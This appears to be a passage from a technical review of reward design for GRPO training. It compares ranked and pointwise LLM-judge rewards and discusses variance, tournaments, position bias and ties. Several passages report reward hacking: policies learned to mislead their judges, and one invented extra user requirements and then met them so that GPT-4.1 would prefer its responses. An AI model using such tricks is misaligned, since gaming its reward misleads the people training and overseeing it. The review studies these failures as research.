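The ranking prompt shows the judge the attempts together, but it also includes the correct answer, which the pointwise prompt leaves out. All the ranked attempts reached that answer, so the judge can't use it to separate them by their conclusions, but it may help the judge spot a derivation that was heading toward a different answer. In the medical experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, adding a reference answer helped a pointwise judge considerably.

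The pointwise judge also scored wrong answers, so a wrong answer with persuasive reasoning could earn a high reward, whereas the ranking reward gives every wrong answer zero. Since most of ranking's advantage was in accuracy, this difference could explain much of the result.

Ranking can also give the judge more influence. Both rewards can vary by up to 1, but pointwise scores often use only part of their range, while a ranking without a tie for first or last place always uses all of it. Suppose a pointwise judge gives the four correct attempts 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and gives four wrong attempts 0.5 each:

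| Attempt | Advantage with pointwise scores | Advantage with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | +1.19 | +1.79 |
| B and C (0.8) | +1.03 | +0.89 |
| D (0.6) | +0.72 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers (0.5) | −0.99 | −0.89 |

The judges produce the same order, but the gap between A and D is almost four times as large with ranking. Giving a pointwise judge more weight might have had a similar effect.

A fairer test would give the pointwise judge the correct answer, apply its scores only to correct attempts, and convert them to win rates with the same formula. Then the only difference would be whether the judge saw the attempts together. Jia and colleagues did not run this test, so their experiment supports the ranking reward as a whole more than it supports side-by-side judging itself.

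### Are rankings more stable?

To test stability, Jia and colleagues assigned rewards four times to the same eight attempts at each of 500 problems, with the judge's temperature at 0.7. An attempt's reward varied less across the repeats with ranking (average variance 0.016) than with pointwise scoring (0.026). The researchers suggest that a judge applies a more uniform standard when it reads all the attempts in one call.

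But the ranking reward is fixed at zero for wrong answers and for groups with fewer than two correct ones, so those attempts contribute no variance, and the average appears to include them. If they made up more than about 38% of the sample, the variance among the attempts the judge ranked would be higher than 0.026. Jia and colleagues don't give the share, but the untrained model answered only about half of the benchmark problems correctly, so these zeros could account for the whole reduction.

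The test also doesn't compare the noise with the real differences between attempts in a group, and that comparison is what matters to GRPO. A judge that tied every attempt would have no variance, but the policy would learn nothing from it. If eight correct attempts have no ties, their ranking rewards have a variance of 0.107, so noise of 0.016 would be small in comparison. The corresponding variance for the pointwise scores isn't reported. Repeatability alone is also a poor guide to how well a judge trains a policy. Zhang and colleagues tested different formats for rubric verdicts and found that a bare verdict was the most repeatable, but a verdict followed by a critique usually trained the better policy.

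### Ranks from separate scores

Training can use the order of trajectories even when the judge scores each one separately. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained writing policies with two existing reward models that score one response at a time, then repeated the training with those scores converted into evenly spaced ranks. On WritingBench, a test of writing quality, scores rose from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. These gains are modest, but the conversion is easy to add to any pointwise judge. Ranks also slightly outperformed separately normalized scores in Song and colleagues' work on caregiver agents.

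*GOPO* (2026) also trained policies on ranked rewards and found higher average rewards than with GRPO throughout training, on training and validation prompts. This is weaker evidence because a policy can also raise its reward by exploiting the reward model.

Niu and colleagues also trained a model to read four responses at once and rank them. With this model, the WritingBench score reached 81.33, far above the others. But they trained it on their own ranked examples, while the two scoring models came from elsewhere, so the gap may reflect the training data as much as the side-by-side format.

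For math and logic problems, they added a small rank bonus to the answer reward:

R = v + 0.1 · tanh(r_max / r − 1)

Here r is the attempt's rank, with 1 the best, and r_max is the worst rank. The bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer above a right one. But when every answer is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, so a low-ranked attempt could get a large negative advantage. Niu and colleagues therefore don't let the advantage of a right answer fall below −0.001. This protects a sound solution that ranks last in a strong group, but it also protects right answers reached through faulty reasoning, which Jia and colleagues wanted to discourage.

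With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached an average math accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO with an answer reward. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 65.9% and 62.9%. The method also re-sorts the ranks to put right answers above wrong ones and shorter right answers above longer ones. Removing the length rule hardly changed accuracy in a separate test, so the length rule probably doesn't explain the gain.

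*Mobile-R1* (2025), a paper about agents that operate phones, defends pointwise scoring, arguing that subtracting the group mean partly cancels a judge's absolute errors. In support, it reports that GPT-4o's scores on a five-level scale matched the majority of three human annotators on 21 of 30 trajectories and missed by one level on the other nine. But those trajectories covered all five levels. Eight attempts at one task may all belong in the same one or two levels, where a one-level error can easily reverse their order.

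### Tournaments and fixed opponents

Another way to rank a group is to compare two attempts at a time. Liu and colleagues, whose policies learned to mislead their pointwise judges, also tried rewarding each attempt by the share of the other seven that a judge considered worse. A group of eight has 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with pointwise scoring. Pairwise comparison didn't prevent reward hacking either. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked the reward severely, and the one trained with a reasoning judge learned a trick suited to comparisons. It wrote extra requirements into its response, as if the user had asked for them, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and prefer the response because it met them.

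A tournament can rank attempts with fewer comparisons than judging every pair. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports. Their judge first ranks the attempts provisionally by comparing each with one that the policy generates at temperature zero. The attempts are then entered in a knockout tournament that pairs the strongest with the weakest first, so that good attempts don't eliminate each other early. For eight attempts, this takes 14 comparisons instead of 28, each made in both orders to offset position bias. On travel tasks, the resulting policy won 32.5% of its comparisons with a reference agent, almost the same as the 32.9% from comparing every pair. Using only the seven provisional comparisons gave 27.8%.

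In the main experiment on travel tasks, the tournament reward reached a win rate of 41.8%, while GRPO with a pointwise judge stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. This is the largest gap in favor of relative rewards, but the tournament judge received the reasoning, tool calls and answer, while the pointwise judge received only the answer. Some of the gap may come from this difference.

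A ranking still gives each trajectory only one number. *ArenaFlow* (2026) starts with the same kind of tournament and then distributes the credit within each trajectory.

Researchers can also compare every attempt with the same outside response, but that response has to be close to the attempts in quality. *QUEST* (2026), which presents a research agent, first scored reports one at a time against a rubric, and about half were tied near the top of the scale with a score of roughly 1. It then scored each report as a win, tie or loss against a stronger model's report, but the policy lost nearly every time, so almost all of its reports were tied at the bottom.

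*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more successful version, in which a judge rates each answer on a five-level scale from much worse to much better than a reference response. The developers found that this worked better than pointwise scores, which had fallen within about a quarter of the reward range in each group. For each prompt, they fixed whether the policy's answer or the reference came first, so that a preference for the first position would affect all the attempts in a group in the same way and GRPO would subtract most of it. The judge still preferred longer answers, so they added a length penalty.

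### What does ranking give up?

Putting all the attempts in one prompt introduces position bias, which a pointwise judge largely avoids. If the judge tends to favor the first attempt in the prompt, shuffling the attempts turns that bias into noise but doesn't remove its effect. Ranking the group again in another order would reduce the noise but require a second call.

The prompt also gets long. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that scoring a whole list takes one call regardless of its length, but the number of tokens grows in proportion to the list. Eight trajectories of 5,000 tokens each make a prompt of more than 40,000 tokens, and the judge must match each mistake to the right attempt. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight because very large groups can confuse the judge. *IRPM* (2026) addresses the computational load differently, using comparisons only to train a judge, which then scores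 each response separately.

The strongest result in favor of pointwise scoring comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which added features that a judge likes but that don't make an answer better. These reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by absolute scores. When two answers are about equally good, such a feature may be the easiest difference for a comparing judge to find. The study tested evaluation, not training, and GRPO also responds to score changes that don't reverse the order, so the 9% may understate how much the same features would affect a pointwise reward.

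A judge that must choose a winner will also choose one when the trajectories are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, when a pair had nearly identical pointwise scores, the judge often picked a different winner when it repeated the comparison. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a judge with a mode that requires a strict ranking, which they consider a better signal for GRPO. If evenly spaced ranks are the only reward, a strict ranking of eight equally good attempts still gives the first an advantage of +1.53 and the last −1.53.

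Jia and colleagues' judge can declare ties, but this helps only when it does so. Suppose all eight answers are right and the judge ties seven of them but ranks one lower because of a trivial flaw. The seven each get a ranking reward of +0.07 and the other gets −0.5. GRPO turns these into +0.38 and −2.65, just as it does when pointwise scores are nearly tied, so ranking doesn't solve that problem.

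A ranking also doesn't show how good the group is as a whole. The best of eight poor derivations gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. This makes little difference to a GRPO update, which discards the group's average, but it makes training harder to monitor. Agnihotri and Kapoor could look for reward hacking by comparing their judge's average reward with the policy's true accuracy, but the average ranking reward is always zero, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with win rates and tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o, a fixed opponent outside the group.
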